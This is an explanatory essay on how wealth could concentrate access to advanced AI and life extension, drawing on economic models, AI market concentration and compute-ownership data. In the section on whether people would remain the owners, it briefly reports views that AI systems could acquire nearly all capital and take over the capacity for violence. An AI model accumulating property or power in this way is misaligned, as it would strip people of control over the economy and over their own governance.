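# How concentrated wealth could gate access to advanced AI and life extension, and the safeguards proposed

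## How wealth can decide who gets a powerful technology

People with more money tend to get new technology sooner. They can pay for it while it is still expensive, they are more likely to own shares in the companies that supply it, and they have more say over the laws that govern it. With most products this matters little. Someone who buys a dishwasher ten years late has only spent more time washing dishes. It could matter a great deal with transformative AI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically valuable work, so that production no longer needs human labour. It could also matter with life extension, meaning treatment that lengthens life, or the healthy part of it, by slowing or reversing ageing. Today's AI systems already do a good deal of skilled work for a fee, while life extension in this sense is still a research aim.

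Discussions of advanced AI and life extension overlap partly because AI may speed up research on ageing. AI is already used in "longevity medicine", which Congdon (2026) describes in *The Ethics of Extending Life* as a mix of genetic testing, monitoring and early treatment. Money also connects the two subjects. Some of the world's richest people fund research on ageing, and Gizmodo's *Life extension could be a threat to human existence* calls the field a growing area of investment for them. It also mentions the billions of Jeff Bezos, whose company Amazon owns many AI data centres.

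A longer life also gives a fortune more time to grow. In Utrecht University's *Will billionaires be immortal?*, the ethicist Chris Wareham argues that wealthy people who live longer will accumulate more through compounding, and that their political power will grow with their wealth. A fortune that grows by 5 per cent a year, after inflation and spending, multiplies about sevenfold in 40 years and about fiftyfold in 80. Heirs can keep a fortune invested too, however, so the owner's extra years matter only so far as death would have broken the fortune up, through estate taxes, division among children or heirs' overspending. According to the economist Philip Trammell in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, owners who never die would remove one of the shocks that have kept family fortunes from growing indefinitely, but family trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly could have much the same effect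 with ordinary lifespans. In that case, life extension would strengthen a concentration of wealth that has other causes.

### Price, ownership and influence

Wealth limits access most directly through price. Longevity medicine is a current example. Congdon reports that patients often get it at concierge clinics, which offer closer attention to people who pay out of pocket. Jordan Weiss, a researcher on ageing at New York University whom Congdon interviewed, points out that even if every intervention were free, patients would still have to interpret a mass of test results. Wealthy patients pay someone to do this, but most primary care doesn't offer the service.

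In *Life Extension and Civic Virtue*, Blake (2025) expects life-extending treatment to reach the wealthy first for the same reason other desirable medicines have. One of his precedents is the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes, which richer patients in the United States have found easier to get. He is inferring from past cases, and the American one may exaggerate the problem for countries where a public insurer buys medicines for everyone.

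The owner of a technology can also turn away customers who are able to pay. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying AI model, both priced at 8 dollars per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a user puts in and 40 dollars per million that come out. Anyone may use Fable, which carries safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. An organisation that wants Mythos for security work or biomedical research has to apply, and Anthropic decides whether to grant access. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to an earlier version before it expanded the programme to more than 200 companies and governments. OpenAI has a similar two-tier system.

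An owner can also keep a product from everyone for a time. Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, saying that safety measures need to catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is not evidence that the company favours the rich, but it shows that whoever controls the company controls access to the model. People with money can become owners more easily. Trammell notes that young firms often grow fastest while they are still private, when their founders, early employees and large investors hold nearly all the shares.

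*SENSible Question*, a column on the longevity site lifespan.io, discusses the same worry about medicine, that billionaires who back therapeutics startups will hoard the results for themselves. Hoarding seems less likely than a high price, since a company can usually earn more by selling a treatment widely than by keeping it secret. But an owner with enough money does not have to care about earning more.

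Wealth can also decide who gets a technology by influencing the rules. Laws settle who may sell a treatment, what insurers must cover, which AI models a company may release and how heavily the state taxes the profits. In the United States, rich donors can give unlimited sums to super PACs, committees that campaign for or against candidates without coordinating with them. Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that super PACs backed by the AI industry wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) examined campaign finance records for The Intercept and found that the two leading networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a losing candidate who had written an AI regulation bill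 in New York's legislature.

The two networks do not share a position on regulation, so their combined spending is not the spending of one side, and nobody can say how the vote would have gone without the money. Political spending gets donors a hearing more reliably than it gets them the result they want. In the general election, the AI super PACs' largest bet, in South Carolina, failed, and Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

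The economist Paul Krugman argues that AI will probably do more harm in a country whose politics already favours the very wealthy. Trammell shares some of this worry but thinks redistribution should become easier if most income comes from owning things, for as long as democracy lasts. The state would no longer need to let people keep a large share of their income to encourage hard work. The disagreement is about whether voters will keep their power once employers no longer need their labour.

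The three routes can operate separately. A subsidy helps a patient who cannot pay, but not if the owner refuses to sell. Requiring the owner to sell to any buyer still excludes people who cannot afford the price. People who can change the law can undo either measure.

### Delay and exclusion

Defenders of early, expensive access usually reply that prices fall. How much comfort this offers depends on the speed. Suppose a treatment costs 200,000 dollars and a household can pay 5,000. The price has to fall to one fortieth of its starting level. If it falls by a fifth each year, the wait in years is

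ln(40) / ln(1/0.8) ≈ 16.5,

or about 17 years. If the price falls 13-fold each year, the wait is ln(40) / ln(13) ≈ 1.4 years, which is under a year and a half. A richer household that can pay 50,000 dollars waits about six years at the slower rate, so it gets the treatment some ten years before its neighbour.

The 13-fold rate comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which measured how fast the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests fell. The rate describes computation, and there is little reason to expect the cost of a treatment that needs drug manufacture, clinics and trained staff to fall as fast.

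The calculation also assumes that the price keeps falling. If the treatment costs 8,000 dollars to make and nobody finds a cheaper method, the delay becomes permanent for the household with 5,000 dollars unless it gets help. A patent holder can also exclude the household by keeping the price high until the patent expires. An owner who refuses to sell or a law that forbids the sale can have the same effect.

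Life extension poses a further difficulty because people die while they wait. A 17-year delay is an inconvenience for someone aged 30 but very likely excludes someone aged 80. Wareham doubts the trickle-down argument because the process tends to be long, many people die sooner than they need to in the meantime, and large gaps in access persist even for older medicines. A statement such as "everyone will have it within 20 years" can therefore be true of a population even though many of its current members will die before they get access.

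So far, AI looks more like a case of delayed access. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* measured a lag of a year or less between the frontier and the best open-weight models that can run on a consumer graphics chip. (Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them on suitable hardware.) Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* forecast that many other companies would have models in the same class as Anthropic's restricted model within 6 to 12 months.

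If a technology keeps improving, someone who gets each new capability a year late will never have the newest one. That delay hardly matters for homework help, but it may largely determine whether a firm can defend its network against attackers with newer tools, or whether a trader can bid successfully against faster rivals.

### Having less than others, and having too little

That example depends on relative position, which is separate from whether people have what they need. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an extreme case, a future so rich that a little redistribution lets even the poor "live like kings" while a few immortal trillionaires control most of the wealth. Nobody in that world goes without food or medicine, yet the gap between rich and poor is larger than any in history. People can also be in severe need where the gap is small, as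 in a poor village where nobody can afford a doctor.

Health figures often leave open whether the problem is unmet need or the gap between rich and poor. Congdon cites a 2016 study of the United States that found a difference of 14.6 years in life expectancy between the top and bottom 1 per cent of men by income. If a new treatment gave the richest men ten more years and the poorest none, the difference would rise to 24.6 years, although no one would live less long than before. Someone who cares only about unmet need might see no new wrong there, or might say that the poor now lack ten years that medicine could have given them. Blake sees a harm in the gap itself, because citizens who expect to live to 160 may come to see those who expect 80 as a different sort of creature, and may stop listening to them.

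Relative wealth also matters for goods whose supply economic growth can't increase. Trammell's example is the world's most beautiful beach, whose price the very rich can bid up without limit. A more serious example is political influence, where a larger share for some people means a smaller share for others.

### Income from owning things

Much of the argument about AI concerns income from ownership. A country's income divides into the labour share, which is pay for work, and the capital share, which goes to the owners of productive assets such as machines, buildings and software. Trammell puts the capital share in developed countries at between 20 and 40 per cent historically. The larger this share, the more concentrated ownership can add to income inequality. Trammell notes that two firms grow most of America's carrots, but this adds very little to income inequality because carrots bring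 in a tiny part of national income. Concentrated ownership of compute, the chips and data centres on which AI models are trained and run, would add much more if AI did most of the work.

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. It is half the average gap between two people picked at random, divided by the average amount per person. Trammell gives the United States a Gini of 0.42 for income before redistribution, so the average gap between two Americans picked at random is 84 per cent of the average income. The Gini for wealth is 0.75, and about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth or owe more than they own. If the capital share rose until all income came from capital, and everyone held the same mix of assets in different amounts, the Gini for income would also rise to about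 0.75.

Income from capital has two parts, and the difference matters for taxation. Suppose an investor will put 100 million dollars into a data centre only if it earns at least 8 million a year, allowing for the risk. That minimum is the normal return. If the data centre faces no competition and earns 20 million, the extra 12 million is rent, the economic term for any income above the normal return, such as income from a monopoly or a scarce site. A tax that takes part of the 12 million doesn't change the investor's decision, but a tax that cuts into the 8 million may stop the data centre from being built. In practice, the two parts are hard to separate. Buyers pay a single price for a farm's land and its irrigation system, and a huge profit on an AI company may be partly the reward for making a kind of investment that usually fails.

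Proposals for spreading access and income fall into four families. Taxes take part of what owners earn or hold; Korinek and Lockwood (2026) examine taxes on robots, compute and the tokens a model produces. Contracts bind companies in advance; under a windfall clause, for example, an AI company commits to giving away part of its profits if they become extremely large. Public shareholdings make citizens owners, either jointly through a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, or individually through universal basic capital, a share in productive assets for each person. Under public provision, the state supplies the service or treatment or pays for it. Taxes or the returns of a public fund can also pay for universal basic income, a regular and unconditional cash payment to everyone. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks several of these schemes by how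 much control over capital they give citizens, with basic income near the low end, sovereign wealth funds above it and universal basic capital higher still.

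## Economic models: when owning machines concentrates income

A share in capital is worth most to citizens when capital earns most of the income. In rich countries, wages still make up the larger part of income. Whether advanced AI would reverse this depends heavily on how easily machines can replace workers. Economists had formulas for this long before language models existed, but they disagree about which numbers to use in them once AI is far more capable, and about whether the formulas would still describe the world.

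### Machines that need workers and machines that replace them

In the past, accumulating capital has not made its owners ever richer relative to workers. Trammell explains why with the example of a carpenter, who has two hands and gets little use from a third hammer. When owners add machines faster than the workforce grows, each new machine earns less than the one before it. Workers become more valuable to employers because each has more equipment. Since the owners have more machines but earn less from each, their total income can rise or fall.

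Whether owning machines concentrates income depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms change their ratio of machines to workers when the relative cost of the two changes by 1 per cent. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht gives an example in which wages rise 10 per cent relative to equipment costs and firms respond by using 20 per cent more equipment relative to labour, so the elasticity is 2. Economists call machines and workers gross substitutes when the elasticity is above 1, and gross complements when it is below 1.

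The usual formula for an economy with a constant elasticity is

Y = (aK^t + (1 − a)L^t)^(1/t),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, a is the weight on capital, and t fixes the elasticity, which equals 1/(1 − t). If each machine and each worker earns what the last one added to output, the capital share is

aK^t / (aK^t + (1 − a)L^t).

Suppose K and L both start at 1 and a is 0.3, so output is 1 and the capital share is 30 per cent. Capital then grows tenfold while the workforce stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, t is −1, so aK^t falls from 0.3 to 0.03 and the capital share falls to 0.03/0.73, or about 4 per cent. At an elasticity of 2, t is 0.5, so aK^t rises to about 0.95 and the capital share rises to 0.95/1.65, or about 58 per cent.

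| | Output | Total wages | Total capital income | Income per unit of capital | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 30% |
| Tenfold capital, elasticity 0.5 | 1.37 | 1.31 | 0.06 | 0.006 | 4% |
| Tenfold capital, elasticity 1 | 2.00 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 30% |
| Tenfold capital, elasticity 2 | 2.72 | 1.15 | 1.56 | 0.156 | 58% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in the owners' capital cuts their income to a fifth of what it was. Trammell compares them to the owners of oases who keep digging until the desert is a swamp and nobody will pay for water. At an elasticity of 2, the same increase in capital raises their income about fivefold, because each machine still earns about half of what it did at the start.

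Wages rise in every row of the table, so a growing capital share doesn't have to make workers poorer, but they gain less than the owners do.

Wages can fall if new machines do the workers' own jobs. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) models a machine that substitutes perfectly for a human worker and operates alongside traditional capital. Each machine earns what it produces, but it also adds to the supply of labour relative to traditional capital, which lowers wages and raises the income of traditional capital's owners. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and traditional capital is 1 and traditional capital starts with 30 per cent of income, adding one machine worker for every human cuts wages by about 19 per cent and raises the income of traditional capital by about 62 per cent.

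This is one of two ways innovation widens inequality, according to Korinek and Stiglitz. The other, which would exist even if AI changed nobody's wage, is the surplus that innovators earn beyond their costs when rivals cannot easily enter the market.

### Piketty on the past and the future

In December 2025, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel applied the substitution argument to the economist Thomas Piketty's work. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), Piketty argued that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. Rich people save more of their income and earn more on what they save. But their saving pushes up the capital share only if the elasticity is above 1. Below 1, their saving drives down the return on capital and raises wages, so the process corrects itself.

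Trammell and Patel think Piketty was probably wrong about the past. They cite Knoblach and colleagues' review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that American firms cannot easily substitute capital for labour. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. The pace of growth also counts against Piketty. If machines had been able to replace workers all along, capital could have sustained growth by itself, and each advance in technology would have permanently raised the growth rate. Instead, the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady pace for centuries.

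Piketty had some evidence from Britain and France, which had less capital relative to output in the mid-twentieth century than before or since. With a low elasticity, that scarcity should have raised the capital share, but the share dipped. Trammell and Patel reply that both countries regulated capital unusually heavily at the time. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who left out housing, corrected for depreciation and relative prices, and found that the capital stock and the capital share moved in opposite directions.

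The case about the past seems strong, but it doesn't show what happens once machines need no workers, because no economy has had such machines. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Trammell said that in a sense nothing has yet been completely automated. Even if a factory has no one on the floor, people mined the ore and designed the equipment. Across the whole supply chain, the capital share of American computers and electronics is stable at about 50 per cent.

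Trammell and Patel define full automation as a world with abundant capital in which every good and service has a machine-made version that buyers accept as a close substitute. People might still work, perhaps for high wages, but production would not depend on them. Robots and computers would stay useful as they multiplied because they would no longer need people to work with them. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour would be above 1, and as capital accumulated, its owners' share of income would approach 100 per cent. Piketty would then be right about the future, for a reason that did not hold in the period he studied.

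### From a larger capital share to larger fortunes

Trammell and Patel expect full automation to push the American Gini for income beyond 0.75, the present figure for wealth, because people own different mixes of assets. Real estate, mostly the family home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house contributes nothing to producing chips, robots or energy. Company shares are likely to gain much more value. The wealthiest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares held by Americans, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, and the bottom half own 1 per cent. Even if everyone within each group owned the same amount, the Gini for share ownership would be 0.9, so the true figure is probably well above that. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned no shares.

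If everyone faced the same tax rate from these starting positions, saved the same fraction, earned the same return and suffered no shocks, income inequality would settle at a high level, which Trammell and Patel illustrate with a Gini coefficient of 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Unequal saving would push inequality higher. Suppose two families have equal fortunes and no wages, and capital earns 20 per cent a year. One family reinvests 60 per cent of its income and the other 40 per cent, so their fortunes grow by 12 and 8 per cent a year. After 50 years the thriftier family is about six times as rich. In today's economy the other family could also live on its wages, which would rise as capital grew across the economy.

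Unequal returns would have the same effect. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones between 1980 and 2010, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Trammell and Patel add that private companies, which are closed to most savers, held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in secret technology, which outsiders struggle to price and which would lose some of its value if the details were published. Large investors can afford to investigate, so they will pay more for the shares than the public would.

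Trammell sounded less worried about this in June 2026. He told Patel that private companies still make up well under a fifth of the market value of American firms above a very small size. He guessed that AI would reduce the cost of the disclosures that keep firms from going public, and that ordinary people would find it easier to own a share of the whole economy. Unequal returns therefore look like the less certain of the two sources of divergence. Unequal saving would be enough by itself if some families kept saving more than others for generations and nothing broke up their fortunes.

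An earlier paper, *Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2019), reaches a similar conclusion with a model that doesn't assume full automation. In the model, automation raises firms' demand for capital, and people supply the extra capital only if they earn a higher return on it, so those who already own assets accumulate wealth faster. Because capital is more expensive, firms also invest less than they otherwise would, and wages can stagnate or fall even in the long run. Many textbook models rule this out by assuming that savers will supply any amount of capital at the same return.

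Moll and colleagues showed that, in their model, total incomes among people who earn the same wage follow a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very high incomes. The thickness of the tail exactly equals the net capital share, which is capital's share of income after depreciation. If that share were 30 per cent, the top 1 per cent of such a group would receive about 4 per cent of the group's income, and if it were 58 per cent, they would receive about 14 per cent. The death rate does not appear in the formula because owners who live longer would accumulate wealth for longer but at a lower return.

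The model assumes that heirs start with nothing, so it leaves out the dynasties that worry Trammell and Patel. When Moll and colleagues ran it with figures for the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980, the model accounted for about 60 per cent of the change in relative wages. They presented this as a first exploration of what such models imply, so it is better evidence that the mechanism could have had a large effect than that it did.

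Inequality between countries might widen too. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they could import equipment for their underused workers to operate. Once capital no longer needs labour, low wages give investors no reason to build in poor countries. Trammell and Patel expect each country's relative income per person to stay roughly proportional to its initial capital per person. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but owners of natural resources receive only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own much of the resource wealth in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

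### How close the capital share could get to 100 per cent

Albrecht accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but objects to concluding from this that the share will reach 100 per cent. Labour's share could vanish if machines were perfect substitutes for people in everything, which he thinks is a much stronger condition than an elasticity of substitution above 1. Without perfect substitution, labour's share vanishes only if capital keeps growing without limit relative to labour. Investors will keep adding capital only while the return covers depreciation plus what they require for waiting, which he puts at 3 to 5 per cent a year. If the return falls below that total, accumulation stops and labour keeps some share of income.

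In the economy in the table, the outcome is sensitive to the return investors require. At an elasticity of 2, the income per unit of capital starts at 30 per cent a year and falls as capital accumulates, but never below 9 per cent. If investors need 15 per cent a year to cover depreciation and compensate them for waiting, they stop investing when capital has grown about twelvefold, and the capital share settles at 60 per cent. If they need 10 per cent, they stop when capital has grown 441-fold, at a share of 90 per cent. If they need less than 9 per cent, they never stop, and the share approaches 100 per cent. Albrecht is right that the extreme result depends on a fairly exact condition, but the inequality is less dependent on it, since a world in which owners receive 90 per cent of income has most of the same problems.

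He also argues that the progress that makes machines better at replacing workers makes existing machines obsolete sooner. A chip may wear out at 5 per cent a year and lose another 20 to 30 per cent of its value because next year's chip is better. If depreciation is 30 per cent and investors want 3 per cent for waiting, capital has to return 33 per cent a year indefinitely. This does discourage investment, but perhaps less than it seems to, because a chip becomes obsolete when a better or cheaper one goes on sale, and the same savings then buy more computing power. The total value of the chips can stagnate while the work they do keeps growing.

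Albrecht is more persuasive when he complains that Trammell and Patel pass over the period in between. An economy might spend decades with a capital share of 50 to 70 per cent. People would still live partly on wages, and training or wage subsidies would still have some effect. He thinks a heavy capital tax, the remedy Trammell and Patel favour, would hurt workers in such an economy, which is a question of tax theory.

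In the June 2026 interview, Trammell raised a further doubt, telling Patel that full automation could raise or lower the capital share depending on what people want to buy. Some services, such as ballet, are valuable because a person performs them. If people soon have all the machine-made goods they want, the price of those goods falls faster than their quantity rises, and people spend a larger share of their money on human services. The production formula also describes this if K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L is the quantity of human services, and the elasticity depends on buyers' tastes. With an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in machine-made goods would cut their share of spending from 30 to 4 per cent.

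Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, described to Patel an experiment on such tastes. Participants bid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they valued a print by a person far more than one by an AI. Learning that there were 500 copies lowered the price of the human print a lot but made no difference to the AI print. Imas thinks buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. He would extend the idea to jobs such as medicine, where a patient might pay extra for a doctor to deliver a machine's diagnosis. The experiment cannot show how much of an economy's spending would follow this pattern, and Imas says economists lack the data on consumer demand to know.

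Trammell guesses that income will shift from labor to capital, because machines will also supply goods that nobody has thought of yet. A medieval Mongolian who imagined great wealth might have expected people to tire of yurts and yoghurt and spend everything on singers. Instead, people found other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. The evidence from computing is mixed. Patel noted that the number of transistors has grown about a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on them has been falling. But Patel also noted that a leading AI chip, the H100, cost more to rent in June 2026 than three years earlier.

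Trammell also told Patel that average tastes may matter less over time, because people who never tire of owning more capital, whether for power, philanthropy or exploring space, will save the most. They will come to hold most of the wealth, and their preferences will then determine most of what the economy produces. The capital share will therefore stay low only if the largest owners, as well as most other people, want human services.

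### Whether people would remain the owners

All these calculations take ownership as given. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he disputes the premises they leave unstated. One is that humans will keep owning the capital and making sensible decisions about it when machines think better than they do. Another is that courts will respect property of unlimited size. Redistribution also requires a government that can collect taxes from the owners. Mowshowitz expects that AI systems, if they could hold property, would invest better than people and end up with nearly everything.

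Trammell and Patel do defend one of these premises, that ordinary people could keep political power after their labour had lost its value. They argue that power can come from being able to do serious damage as well as from being needed at work, and that an imaginative society could build institutions on that basis. Zvi sides with critics who think machines would take over the capacity for violence along with the work. This disagreement can't be settled with the economic models. Imas said in the interview with Patel that the mathematical models he and Trammell use contain no politics.

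Zvi also questions whether the inequality would be so bad. If one person has a nice apartment and a million dollars and another has the Andromeda galaxy, he does not see what the first has to complain about, so long as the second can't use the galaxy to take over everything else. He worries about wealth that turns into power, and about people who own nothing and can no longer earn anything, since even cheap goods would be out of reach with no income. But he thinks a very small tax in such a rich world would keep everyone comfortable, if anyone could enforce it. A Gini coefficient cannot settle this disagreement, which is about values as much as forecasts.

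His impatience with Albrecht is less fair. He asks why anyone would discuss how easily capital substitutes for labour once it has replaced labour completely. But Albrecht was mostly writing about the years before that, when voters would choose most of the policies.

In the more recent *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) include a case in which AI systems keep the income they earn and buy machines with it. They note that this affects the people left out in the same way as foreign ownership. Inequality among humans might shrink again, since rich and poor would share a stagnant economy alongside a booming one owned by AI systems.

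### Why hardware could earn more than software

Growiec and colleagues mainly consider cases in which people still own the AI. They separate physical capital, which includes factories, robots and compute, from AI software, whereas most models lump the two together as capital. Physical capital needs instructions, which come from human thinking, AI software or a mixture of the two. Neither physical capital nor instructions can produce anything alone, so the researchers treat them as gross complements. Whether human thinking and AI software are complements or substitutes depends on how capable the AI is, and the researchers work through three scenarios.

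If AI remains a tool, production requires both human thinking and software. AI raises output and at first brings its owners a growing income. As software becomes plentiful, human thinking becomes scarce by comparison, and software's share of income falls back towards zero. The income then goes to workers and owners of physical capital, and inequality returns towards its earlier level.

If AI can perform some essential tasks alone but not others, output rises further and the period of high inequality may last longer. Workers move into the tasks that still need them. Because those tasks limit total output, a growing share of spending goes to them, and the long-run division of income ends up much the same as when AI was only a tool. Labour can therefore keep a healthy share of income despite extensive automation, provided that the remaining human tasks are essential.

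With transformative AI, no essential task needs a person, and the shares of income going to labour and to AI software both go to zero. A company can copy a program at almost no cost, but once every chip is busy, another copy is useless without another chip. Buyers then compete for chips, and the income goes to the owners of hardware. In the earlier formula, if physical capital starts with 30 per cent of income and the elasticity of substitution between it and instructions is 0.5, a tenfold increase in instructions with no added hardware raises the hardware's share to 81 per cent.

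Growiec and colleagues expect that income from software may surge between the arrival of transformative AI and the time when hardware runs short. Because fewer people own AI software than own capital in general, inequality could overshoot during the surge and then fall somewhat.

The result requires instructions to keep outgrowing the hardware. But Growiec and colleagues also assume that the two will grow at the same rate in the long run, and if the rates were exactly equal, their example formula would hold the hardware share steady below 100 per cent. Their conclusion that hardware takes everything is therefore safer as a claim that its share will rise. Korinek and Stiglitz made the more general argument in 2017 that once machines can reproduce labour, the long-run gains go to whatever nobody can reproduce. That might be chips for a time, or energy or land if factories can make chips as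 fast as anyone wants them. Trammell and Patel expect the natural-resource share to approach 100 per cent eventually, when robot factories and solar panels fill the planet, but think it could stay low for a long time first.

Who receives the income from AI also depends heavily on how much AI companies can charge. Growiec and colleagues largely leave monopoly power out of their framework and assume that owners of hardware, software and skill earn roughly what those inputs contribute to output. If many companies sold equally good AI models, competition would push prices down towards the cost of running them, which is mostly the cost of hardware. A company with no serious rival could charge far more, and part of the income that goes to hardware owners in the framework would go to the software's owner instead.

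### Why few companies may sell the software

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and the technology researcher Jai Vipra give reasons to expect few sellers of leading AI models. Training such a model costs a great deal upfront, whereas answering one more question costs little, so the company with the most customers can spread its training cost over the most sales. The same model can also edit text, plan a holiday and check computer code, so a specialist in any one of these competes against a firm that has already covered its costs from other uses.

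Training costs have also been rising. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on compute for leading models had roughly tripled each year for about 15 years. Suppose AI companies together earn $12 billion a year more than it costs to run their models, and each must spend $3 billion a year to keep up with the leaders. The market can then support four companies. If the cost of keeping up triples each year while the surplus only doubles, the market can support two companies after one year and one after two. If the surplus also triples, the market can still support four. Korinek and Vipra did not know which would grow faster, and their analysis offers no way to predict this.

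New entrants also need inputs that others control. Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for data centre graphics chips, according to one estimate from early 2024. This complicates the prediction that hardware owners will prosper, because a near-monopoly seller can take much of the rise in the hardware's price before data centre owners benefit. Google and Meta can get data from their own platforms, while many publishers block the programs that other AI developers use to collect text. Skilled researchers prefer employers with plenty of compute, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move.

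Korinek and Vipra compare the AI market to that for online platforms in the early 2000s, where years of fierce, unprofitable competition left one or a few survivors in each field. AI companies have similar economies of scale, and their customers may be just as slow to switch. Network effects are weaker, because a person who uses ChatGPT gains little when others join. But AI has its own feedback loop, in which a laboratory with the best model can use it to build the next one faster and may pull further ahead each time. If a model could improve itself without human help, Korinek and Vipra think the leader's advantage might grow into a monopoly.

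Evidence at the time suggested the opposite. In September 2023, Korinek and Vipra had described a market that OpenAI dominated with a single model, GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had released better models than the original GPT-4, and prices barely covered the cost of running them. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra concluded that concentration would be little cause for worry if competition stayed that fierce. But xAI had Musk's money, so its success is weak evidence that others could enter the market, and low prices are as consistent with the early stage of the platform story as with lasting competition.

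In the interview with Patel, Imas said that most of the benefit of electricity went to the people and businesses that used it, even though electricity companies are often monopolies, while social media platforms kept much of the gain from their services. He thought AI would look more like electricity if open-weight models stayed only six to nine months behind the best ones. Trammell warned that a laboratory with rivals close behind has less room to slow down for safety. He would prefer a company with a comfortable lead whose shares were widely held, so that who receives the profits would not depend on how many companies sell AI.

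Even if many people owned shares in AI companies, those companies could still limit who uses their products. Korinek and Vipra discuss companies that combine several stages of production, such as Google, which designs chips, trains models and builds them into its office software. Such a company may charge less, because it does not pay another firm's profit margin at each stage, but it may also deny rivals the chips or data they need. A company that sells only models can still choose its customers. OpenAI let Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley use GPT-4 before their competitors could. Korinek and Vipra suggest that the law might eventually have to treat such models like public utilities, which in the United States may not discriminate unreasonably between similar customers.

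## Data on who owns advanced AI, what it costs and who can use it

A company that turns a customer away does less harm if the customer can go to a rival. Who owns the chips partly determines whether there is a rival, because running a large AI model for millions of people takes a great many chips.

### Who owns the chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone had around a quarter of the world total, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to the group's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

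Epoch AI adds up different chips by dividing each one's peak rate for 8-bit calculations by the H100's. By this measure, a million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal 2.3 million H100s, though the real ratio varies with the task. There is no public register of chip purchases, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates ownership from chip sellers' revenue, company disclosures, outside analysts and press reports. The estimates have wide ranges, such as 3.1 to 4.5 million H100 equivalents for Google's own chips.

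Epoch AI attributes chips to the company that controls them, even if outside investors own part of the data centre or a lender could seize the chips after a default. Its figures are therefore a better guide to who decides how the chips are used than to who receives the income from them, much of which goes to the companies' shareholders.

The companies that own the most chips are not always the ones that use them to build leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies, which run data centres for paying customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five leading AI developers in December 2025, in H100 equivalents:

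| Developer | Compute used | 90% range | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

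These add up to about 6.1 million. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, while Epoch AI's figures for Google imply a world total of about 20 million. The five developers therefore used roughly a third of the world's AI compute. Much of the remainder serves other cloud customers or runs existing products. Google and Meta use AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see.

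A newcomer with enough money can therefore rent compute. OpenAI increased its compute about 17-fold in two years by renting. But Epoch AI warned in May 2026 that the top developers may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. Their compute could then grow only about as fast as the total supply of chips, and smaller customers would have to outbid them or wait.

Owning a comparable stock of chips is much harder than renting one. The largest data centre companies were on course to spend $770 billion on new equipment and buildings in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Even these companies depend on a few suppliers. Nvidia's chips account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, including those that compete with Nvidia's.

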